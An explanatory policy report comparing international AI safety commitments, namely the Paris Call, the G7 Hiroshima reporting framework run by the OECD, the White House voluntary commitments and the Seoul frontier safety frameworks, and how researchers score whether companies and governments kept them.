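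The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including cyber incidents, cases where developers lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers, policy makers and researchers make a general commitment to information sharing and reporting, but the text does not specify which incidents a company must report, to whom or how soon.

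**Whistleblowers.** The policy makers, not the companies, promise secure and confidential channels so that employees and others can raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The developers "recognize the importance" of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers.

The signatories also make a commitment that sounds stricter than those above, to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent third-party evaluation. It covers only standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so signatories have nothing to comply with where an authority has done neither.

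### Who signed, and which version to use

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories, a day apart.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
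| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Prime Minister of Canada noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra countries but not why Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is missing from the later list. The company may have withdrawn, or a Dutch official may have worked from a different draft. Anyone citing the signatories should give the date of the list and treat Sakana AI's inclusion as uncertain.

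The wording differs too. In the Canadian version, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version adds "verification". The version with the extra word is the one to quote, because the French presidency hosted the meeting and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it. The change is small but has some significance, because without it the passage would not call for anyone to verify the results.

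The absences matter more than either discrepancy. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies are on the Paris lists: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the new names do rather different work. For example, Synthesia makes AI video presenters, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models.

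### The missing limit on risk

CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call is weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating models, but two companies could still run the same test, get the same alarming result and make opposite decisions about release.

About half of the Paris companies never signed at Seoul, and those that did chose their own limits. A signatory could therefore only partly defend the Paris Call by saying that it builds on Seoul, which already dealt with thresholds. The UK government's Seoul announcement quoted Beth Barnes, the head of METR, saying that "international agreement" on red lines was vital, but the companies had agreed only that each would draw its own. Ministers had planned proposals for shared red lines, but the 2025 Paris summit produced none.

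A stronger argument against a shared limit is that tests for dangerous capabilities are still crude, so a limit that governments and companies agreed in a hurry could be too loose or could stop harmless models. A loose limit might even give a company with a stricter framework an excuse to weaken it. But in 2025 Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both set a limit at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The Paris signatories could have adopted that limit as a minimum and left the others for later.

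### Five questions for a drafter

A promise is much easier to check if its text specifies who will act, what they will do, by when, what evidence will be used to decide whether they did it, and who will check. The table covers these five points for the main Seoul and Paris promises.

| Promise | Who acts | What they do | By when | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: safety framework | Each company | Publish it | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The document | Anyone |
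| Seoul: stopping | Each company | Not develop or deploy | Whenever safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | The company's own assessment | Nobody named |
| Paris: disclosure | Developers | Disclose abilities, limits and known risks | No date | Published information, though gaps are hard to spot | Nobody named |
| Paris: evaluation | Developers | "Support" it | No date | Not specified | Nobody named |
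| Paris: shutdown | Developers | Build the mechanisms | No date | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Paris: incidents | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Share information and report, in general terms | No date | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Paris: whistleblowers | Policy makers | Offer channels | No date | A working channel | Anyone can look for one |

Only the first row, the promise to publish a framework, has a good answer in every column. It is also the least demanding promise, since a company can keep it by publishing a poor framework. The questions cover only whether outsiders can check a promise, so a drafter still has to decide whether it is worth having. The Seoul promise to stop would be worth far more than the promise to publish if outsiders could check it.

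The deadline in a promise can be a calendar date or an event, such as the release of a model. An event works better for recurring conduct, because the duty applies again each time the event happens.

### Rewriting the evaluation clause

The Paris clause on independent evaluation is a good one to repair, because its aim is sound and its qualifiers do most of the damage. A version that answers the five questions might read:

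> If a signatory's new model outscores all its earlier models on the International Network's published test set, the signatory will have an independent evaluator test it before customers first use it. The evaluator will have at least 20 working days to test the model, with and without its safeguards, for help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks and for loss of control. The evaluator will own no stake in the signatory, and its fee will not depend on the findings. On the day of release, the signatory will publish the evaluator's own summary, removing only details that would help someone cause harm. A public AI testing body in a country that has signed the Paris Call will check the dates, the access and any removals, and publish its conclusion within 30 days.

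The International Network of government testing bodies would first have to agree on the test set, then keep replacing it as models improved. Until it does agree, the clause could apply to any model that a company advertises as its most capable. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model, and testing without them shows what a determined attacker might get. The United States has not signed, so Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI could not rely on their home government to check them. For that reason, the checker comes from a country that has signed.

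A signatory would probably object first to the delay. Google and Meta have not promised to wait twenty working days, so if Google finished an equally good model on the same day as OpenAI, it could sell it for four weeks before OpenAI could. The drafter could reduce the delay by letting the evaluator start on a nearly finished version while the company runs its own tests, and then recheck whatever changed. Cutting the period to three days would be a worse concession, since an evaluator needs time to learn how to bring out a new model's full abilities.

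Security is a more serious worry. A model without safeguards is an attractive target for theft, and every outside organisation with access gives attackers another way in. The clause could let evaluators work on the company's own computers without holding a copy of the weights. The company could then watch the tests, which evaluators may dislike.

There may also be too few qualified evaluators. If several companies finish models in the same month, some would have to wait. A fallback clause could let a company release its model if no approved evaluator is free within a fixed period, provided that it publishes the names of those it asked. A company might ask only evaluators it expects to be busy, so the checker should see the correspondence.

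The company's lawyers would object to the precision of a 20-day minimum, because a breach is easy to prove. They would ask for "20 working days where practicable". A drafter could instead offer a short list of exceptions, such as an urgent release to fix a security flaw, and require the company to publish its reason each time it uses one.

The company might also ask to write the summary itself, arguing that an evaluator could misread a result. It would be reasonable to let the company publish a reply alongside the summary. But if the company wrote the summary, readers would again have to rely on its account of its own model.

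## Reporting under the G7 code

The OECD publishes organisations' answers to the G7 code's reporting questionnaire on its website, but it does not check whether they are true.

### From the Trento mandate to the first reports

After the Trento declaration of March 2024, the G7's digital working group, then led by Italy, asked the OECD to develop the monitoring tools. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire. Most were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so some of the organisations that would later submit reports had a say in what they would have to report.

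The OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire that summer. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part between 9 July and 6 September, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* gives 19 July as the starting date and reports that participants found some questions repetitive and some terms unclear, and worried about what would happen to confidential information. They also wanted the questionnaire to fit better with other voluntary reporting schemes, because a company might otherwise have to describe the same safety tests several times in slightly different forms.

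The G7 planned to compare the draft with existing schemes and cut what it could. It finalised the framework in December 2024, and the OECD opened it on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* lists 13 companies that had already promised to report and gives 15 April as the deadline for the first reports. By the end of April, the OECD had received 19 reports, including one from every listed company except Amazon, which reported later that year.

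The repetition remained in the final version. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution, that in about a third of first-round reports, organizations answered some questions by referring back to their earlier answers.

### How an organisation reports

An organisation can report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in an eligible country. Eligible countries are OECD members, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works through the OECD) and others that have adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China fits none of these categories, so a developer based there cannot report. Bogen and colleagues note that the rule also excludes 13 countries in the Friends Group. One is the United Arab Emirates, where two of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments are based.

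The rule on which technology counts is much looser, because the OECD defines advanced AI almost as broadly for these reports as it defines AI in general. One of the first 19 reports came from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes. The right-hand column below gives the closest match in the G7 code, judging by subject.

| Theme | What the organisation describes | Closest action |
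|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How it finds, classifies and tests for risks | 1 |
| Risk management and information security | How it deals with weaknesses, privacy problems and security threats | 6 and 11 |
| Transparency reporting | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits | 3 |
| Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, and how it handles incidents | 5 |
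| Content authentication and provenance | How it tells people that content comes from AI | 7 |
| Research and investment | Its work on safety and on risks to society | 8 |
| Human and global interests | Its efforts to spread the benefits of AI | 9 |

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has no separate themes for actions 2, 4 and 10. Its first theme is labelled "Actions 1, 4, 6, 10", but the label is only a rough guide, because one question under it repeats a phrase from action 3 about "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A reader who wants to know how a company applies a particular action would therefore need to search the whole report.

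The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the procedure:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work.
3. The OECD publishes the answers in full. It can ask for supporting information that it does not publish.
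4. The organisation reports again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additions in between.

The OECD says its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The completeness check is also easy to pass. Several organisations answered "not applicable" to multiple questions, and the OECD still published their reports.

An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire can have its logo displayed on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD warns that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove an organisation that reports late, gives false information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But since OECD staff do not verify the answers, an employee, a journalist or a rival would probably have to spot the contradiction.

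The attestation may be more useful than the brand, because a specific statement is easier to use against a company under consumer or investor law if the company has attested to it.

### What the OECD found in 2025

The OECD published its analysis of the first reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, on 25 September 2025. It covers 20 organisations, the original 19 and one that reported soon afterwards. The analysts compared the answers theme by theme and collected participants' views on the reporting process. They described the results as "preliminary insights". The study summarises what the organisations wrote and involved no testing of their systems.

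The clearest difference was between large and small organisations. Large technology companies concentrated on risks to society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, and described more advanced ways of evaluating them, while smaller organisations concentrated on risks in their own sector. Most organisations told users that they were dealing with AI, but watermarks and other technical ways of marking AI content were mostly in trials at larger firms.

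Organisations also differed in whom they told about risks. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that companies that sell to the public often publish descriptions of their models, while those that sell to other businesses mainly inform clients through contracts. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) presents private disclosure as a habit of smaller developers. Both may be right, since small developers are quite likely to sell to businesses. But large developers that sell to businesses might also disclose privately, so size may not be the real cause.

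The analysis found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that many organisations used red-teaming. However, few had engaged with civil society groups as much as with universities and governments. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier look at the first 19 reports, also found that openness about training data was inconsistent.

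There is little evidence about small organisations. Of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, only six had fewer than 250 employees, so the OECD's comparison in September included at most six small organisations. All of them had volunteered to answer 39 questions about AI risk, so they are unlikely to be typical of small firms.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the large companies. They found that some leading model developers were vague about how their policies worked in practice, or gave short answers with links to their own websites, even though they had the staff to answer in detail. This is consistent with the OECD's finding, because a company can have an advanced testing programme and still describe it badly.

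### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7 digital ministers commended it. Many of the changes respond to complaints about the first round. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, seven Japanese and four American. Most of the interviewees had written the answers themselves. Many had not understood what some questions were for or how much detail to give. Some did not know whether to describe one model or the whole company. The resulting reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

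The OECD (2026) tested the new version with organisations from seven countries and made four main changes:

- **Roles:** The questionnaire separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions that fit its work. In the first round TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, had marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI.
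- **Answers:** Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then see how each one describes it.
- **Agents:** New questions cover AI agents.
- **Tools:** Organisations can refer to entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI instead of describing each tool from scratch.

The answers to the questions about agents give a good idea of how informative the tick-boxes are. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations using version 2.0 build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 describe specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems the model can reach as well as the model itself.

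Producing figures like these from the first round would have taken a lot of guesswork. The figures still depend on what organisations chose to write, and they cover only volunteers, so they do not show that 77 per cent of the industry manages agent risks. The six organisations that use agents but report no specific practice may be more informative than those that report one, since a company has little reason to hide good work.

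Duplication remains a problem in version 2.0. CeSIA, the French safety group, compared this version with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 per cent of the questions concern subjects that the EU rules also cover, and 58 per cent of those, or about 46 per cent of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it, but will have to write a good deal of new text for the Hiroshima report, which would have the advantage of being public.

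With the wider scope, the organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Their reports may help other companies that are buying AI systems, but they will contain very little about how developers train frontier models, which the code was mainly written to address.

### How many have reported, and who is missing

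Published figures for the first round differ mostly because people counted on different dates.

| Date | Reports | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | The first reports |
| June 2025 | 20 | The reports in the OECD's September analysis |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | The reports that Bogen and colleagues studied |
| End of 2025 | 25 | The OECD's total for the year |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | New reports under version 2.0 |

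The figure of 17 sometimes cited is the number of members in the group that helped design the questionnaire. Fewer than half of them had reported when Bogen and colleagues did their study.

春夏冬 compares the 31 reports of October 2026 with the first 19 and finds 12 more. The difference from the OECD's 2025 total of 25 is only six. Neither number measures net growth, because the 31 are fresh reports on a new form and some first-round organisations may not have returned. Only 12 of the first 19 were on the OECD's May 2026 list of pledges for version 2.0. The change in Japanese participation also depends on the starting point. Seven Japanese companies reported in April 2025, the first-round total for Japan reached nine by November 2025, and seven reported under version 2.0.

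By late November 2025, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI and all Chinese developers had yet to report, although Meta and Mistral AI had helped to design the questionnaire. Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI then pledged to use version 2.0. The list of pledges did not include Meta, xAI, Anthropic or Google, although Anthropic and Google had reported in 2025.

Whether a company has pledged to report is weak evidence of whether it has done so. More than 50 organisations made the pledge, so at least 20 of them had not published a report when the count stood at 31. A company can also report without pledging. The OECD's *Browse Reports* page, which has filters for country and reporting period, shows whether a particular developer has reported.

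As of early December 2026, the OECD had not published its formal review of the version 2.0 reports. It originally planned to include reports received by 1 September 2026, but *Inside AI risk management* now gives the cutoff as 15 January 2027, so the review will not appear before then. OECD staff had published two short articles on the 31 reports.

### One question in two reports

The first question in the original version was how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The code does not define that term. OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

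OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a short explanation based on the company's Preparedness Framework. It describes a scorecard for grading a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, and restates OpenAI's rule that "High" models need safeguards. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) opens its answer to the same question with "Please see" and refers the reader to other material.

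Of the two companies, OpenAI answered more directly. This is a difference in reporting style and doesn't show that OpenAI had clearer thresholds, because both companies had published detailed policies elsewhere. Those policies set similar limits for biological weapons in 2025, and readers can compare them without the Hiroshima reports.

Another difficulty is that companies revise their policies, so a link in an annual report is useful only if it leads to the text that applied that year. OpenAI issued a new edition of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on the same day as its report, and the opening of its answer does not specify an edition. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a table of capability thresholds within its recommendations for the whole industry, and a careless reader could mistake these for limits that Anthropic had set for itself in 2025.

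Even with the right editions of these documents, an outsider could not tell from them whether the two companies' tests were equally hard, or whether either company had applied its threshold correctly to a particular model. Checking this would require access to the models or the full test results.

The questionnaire also had simpler questions, such as a yes-or-no question on whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. Two "yes" answers are easy to compare, but one company might have a team that studies every report while the other looks at a few news stories a year. The combination of tick-boxes and text in version 2.0 should help show such differences, provided that companies write something specific in the text.

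### The case for starting with self-description

The framework's main failure is that companies report on their own practices and nobody verifies the reports. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from those they were planning or trying out. Many described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. A company with weak safeguards could therefore produce an impressive report that contains no false statements.

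There were still sensible reasons to begin by collecting descriptions from companies. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the G7 code mostly asks for whatever is "appropriate", so in early 2025 nobody could have certified that a company complied with it. The descriptions let governments learn what companies do before deciding what to require. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed also said that writing the report had made their legal, technical and management teams talk to each other.

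Participants were especially worried about rankings. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some attendees objected strongly. The OECD reports a fear that rankings would penalise honesty, which is a fair concern. If one company admits that it has no process for handling incidents and another conceals the same gap with a page of general statements, a crude scoring system would give the second a higher score. But companies with poor practices also have an interest in avoiding comparison, and outside groups have already scored AI companies without asking permission.

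The argument for a gentle start gets weaker each year. The OECD used its first revision mainly to make reporting easier and bring in more organisations, and postponed verification. Few people may be reading the reports closely. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people working on AI, and about half knew of the framework but not in detail. The researchers found respondents through LinkedIn and professional groups, so awareness is probably lower among ordinary business customers.

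Bogen and colleagues propose that reports state which parts an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when the audit took place and what it found. The OECD would not have to audit anyone, and a small firm could still take part by stating that it had not been audited. Ema and colleagues would prefer to keep audits separate from the framework, but the two positions are compatible, since a company could commission an audit elsewhere and disclose the result in its report. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments could take good reports into account when buying AI systems. A government that did so would have a strong reason to ask for an audit as well, because otherwise it would be rewarding companies for how well they describe themselves.

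## Scoring whether promises were kept

Academics and non-profit groups have done most of the checking on whether companies and governments kept their AI promises. Most of them break a promise into smaller questions, look for evidence on each one and combine the answers into a score. The score depends heavily on which questions they ask and what they accept as evidence.

### The White House commitments

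The most detailed scoring of companies covers eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 narrow yes-or-no questions, called indicators, using wording from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it limits access to staff who need it, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

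That made 480 pairs of company and indicator. For each pair, two researchers separately searched material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They gave a 1 if they found evidence that the company had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if they did not. They agreed on 363 pairs, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

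| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

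There are two figures for model weights because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, and the paper lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. But the detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero. The overall average is about 53 per cent either way.

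The 92 per cent score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because companies that made no sound or image models had nothing to mark and so got full credit. The eight companies that made them still averaged a good 84 per cent. Excluding this commitment lowers the overall average to about 47 per cent across the remaining seven commitments.

The scores also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Wang and colleagues counted every indicator equally, so the seven on public reporting had more than twice the influence of the three on model weights. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average is 49 per cent and Microsoft overtakes Google. Neither weighting is wrong, but a company could quote whichever suits it.

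Some of the lowest scores were on the promises that matter most for severe risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had red-teamed their models for every type of risk listed in the commitments. They were also the only two companies that had arranged to share non-public information with the US government.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

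The difference matters most for model weights. A company has good reason not to publish details of how it protects them, because those details could help a thief. Meta scored zero on all three indicators, but this doesn't show that it let all its staff copy its unreleased models. Some of the other companies mostly don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

The need for secrecy does not fully explain the missing disclosures. At least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something useful without showing attackers how to get past their defences. Anthropic, for instance, had said it had an insider risk programme. Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could probably reveal more without weakening their security.

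A zero on public reporting is much closer to proof of a broken promise, because the company promised to publish the missing document. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on publishing safety evaluations of their flagship model. A company could still argue that its flagship was not powerful enough to count. The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

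A scorer could avoid much of this confusion by using four marks instead of two: kept, broken, no evidence and not applicable. The results would be harder to sum up in a headline, but readers would no longer mistake a lack of evidence for a broken promise.

A score of 1 does not prove good conduct. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment, "protecting children", was too vague to support a stricter test.

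### Why an American pledge is a useful proxy

No comparable study has scored companies on every action in the G7 code, but scores on the White House commitments are a reasonable substitute because the two texts overlap heavily. Both include weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models and control of physical equipment among the hazards to test for, and they set the same standard for programmes against insider threats. Both also cover bounties for reporting flaws, watermarks, public reports and work on the world's greatest challenges.

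Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had already made the White House commitments. So had Nvidia, which joined the Seoul commitments later.

The proxy has limits because the White House signatories are nearly all American, include no Chinese company, and promised nothing like the central Seoul pledge to set thresholds for intolerable risk and stop if a model crosses them. A high score from Wang and colleagues is therefore fair evidence that a company follows much of the G7 code, but it gives almost no indication of whether the company would halt a dangerous model.

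### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 should have been easy to score. In March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six of the 20 signatories as not having published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four companies had joined the original 16 by then.

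*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that failed to publish. The two extra companies are probably IBM and Samsung. METR noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR treated both as partial cases, but a stricter scorer would count them as failures. Even the simplest of the Seoul promises can therefore be defensibly scored at either 70 or 60 per cent.

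The other 12 signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) did publish documents, but xAI's was not finished in time and was still a draft in February 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) as Seoul signatories without a published framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give a framework to the European regulator. It may therefore have a framework that the public cannot read, but that would not satisfy the Seoul promise to publish one.

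### Two assessments of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of the 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Overall score |
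|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These percentages measure how close a company's written policy comes to what might be expected in a mature, dangerous industry, rather than how many promises the company kept. That standard goes beyond what the Seoul text included. Cohere, for example, kept its promise to publish a framework but scored 8 per cent.

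The researchers' most useful figure may be the 54 per cent that a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks. The median company scored 18 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other. G42, for example, commits to an annual external audit, and OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. But all 12 companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

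SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Its involvement doesn't make the score wrong, but it is a good reason to check G42's marks before citing them. The researchers published their reasoning for every mark.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its July 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, testing and treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave grades, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 points appears as a C in the table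 of grades but a C+ in the text, so the points are a better basis for comparing companies.

The index measures more than compliance. One indicator is whether a company supported a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments. A low grade can therefore mean that a company broke a promise, never made one, or disagrees with the institute about what safety requires.

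Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its own reviewers gave the grades. The rankings differ lower down, where Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since the other scorers also count work such as safety research.

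### Two disputed releases

Scorers also disagree about individual models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. Google described the March version as experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

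Nobody disputes the dates, but the Seoul text, which the critics relied on, doesn't settle whether Google kept its promise. The text promises public transparency but sets no deadline for information about a particular model, and it doesn't address experimental releases. Google failed if the report was due on the day the public got access, but passed if it had a month. The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

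The case against xAI is stronger. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to share evaluation results. The draft framework of February 2025 also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August. The company could argue that a draft is not yet a promise, but that argument is weak because the draft was what it had to show at the Seoul deadline.

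### When companies rewrite their promises

Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, and the Seoul text expects them to. Some revisions have made the promises weaker. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and lowered both companies' marks on several criteria:

- **xAI:** In February 2025 it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases also became "may notify".
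- **Google DeepMind:** Version 2.0 of its framework gave a numerical example of dangerous progress, a doubling of the speed of AI research compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" the historical rate. The new version also lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors do, and moved several measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at other companies. The explanation makes the revision easier to judge, but the new commitment is still weaker than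 the original.

The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

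In May 2024, 16 companies made the Seoul promise to stop, with no exception for competition. The companies have a serious argument that if one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from someone less careful. But this was equally true when they made the promise.

Other revisions made the commitments stricter. Google DeepMind's newer framework covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta's second framework has more detail on how a model could cause a catastrophe, and commits the company to publishing a description of how its models should behave. The reviewers still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, partly because it provides for outside review of its risk reports. A revision can strengthen one part of a framework and weaken another, so a single score may hide both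 changes.

Compliance is harder to score when companies revise their policies. If a company promises to pause at a certain threshold, deletes the promise in March and crosses the threshold in April, it has not broken its current policy. A scorer should therefore use the version in force when the company began developing the model, and list later changes separately. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more from February 2026 onwards, so identifying the right version takes some care.

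### How the G7 Research Group scores governments

The best-known scores for governments come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. After each summit, its analysts choose about 20 of the leaders' promises and check what each of the seven countries and the EU did about them. Politicians pay attention to the results. In 2015 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told a press conference that the G7's compliance rate was about 80 per cent and Germany's was 87 per cent.

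Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The analysts average the eight scores and convert the result to a percentage:

percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

On this scale, zero per cent means that every member scored −1. If every member partly kept a promise, the score is 50 per cent, which may make compliance look better or worse than it was, depending on what "partly" meant.

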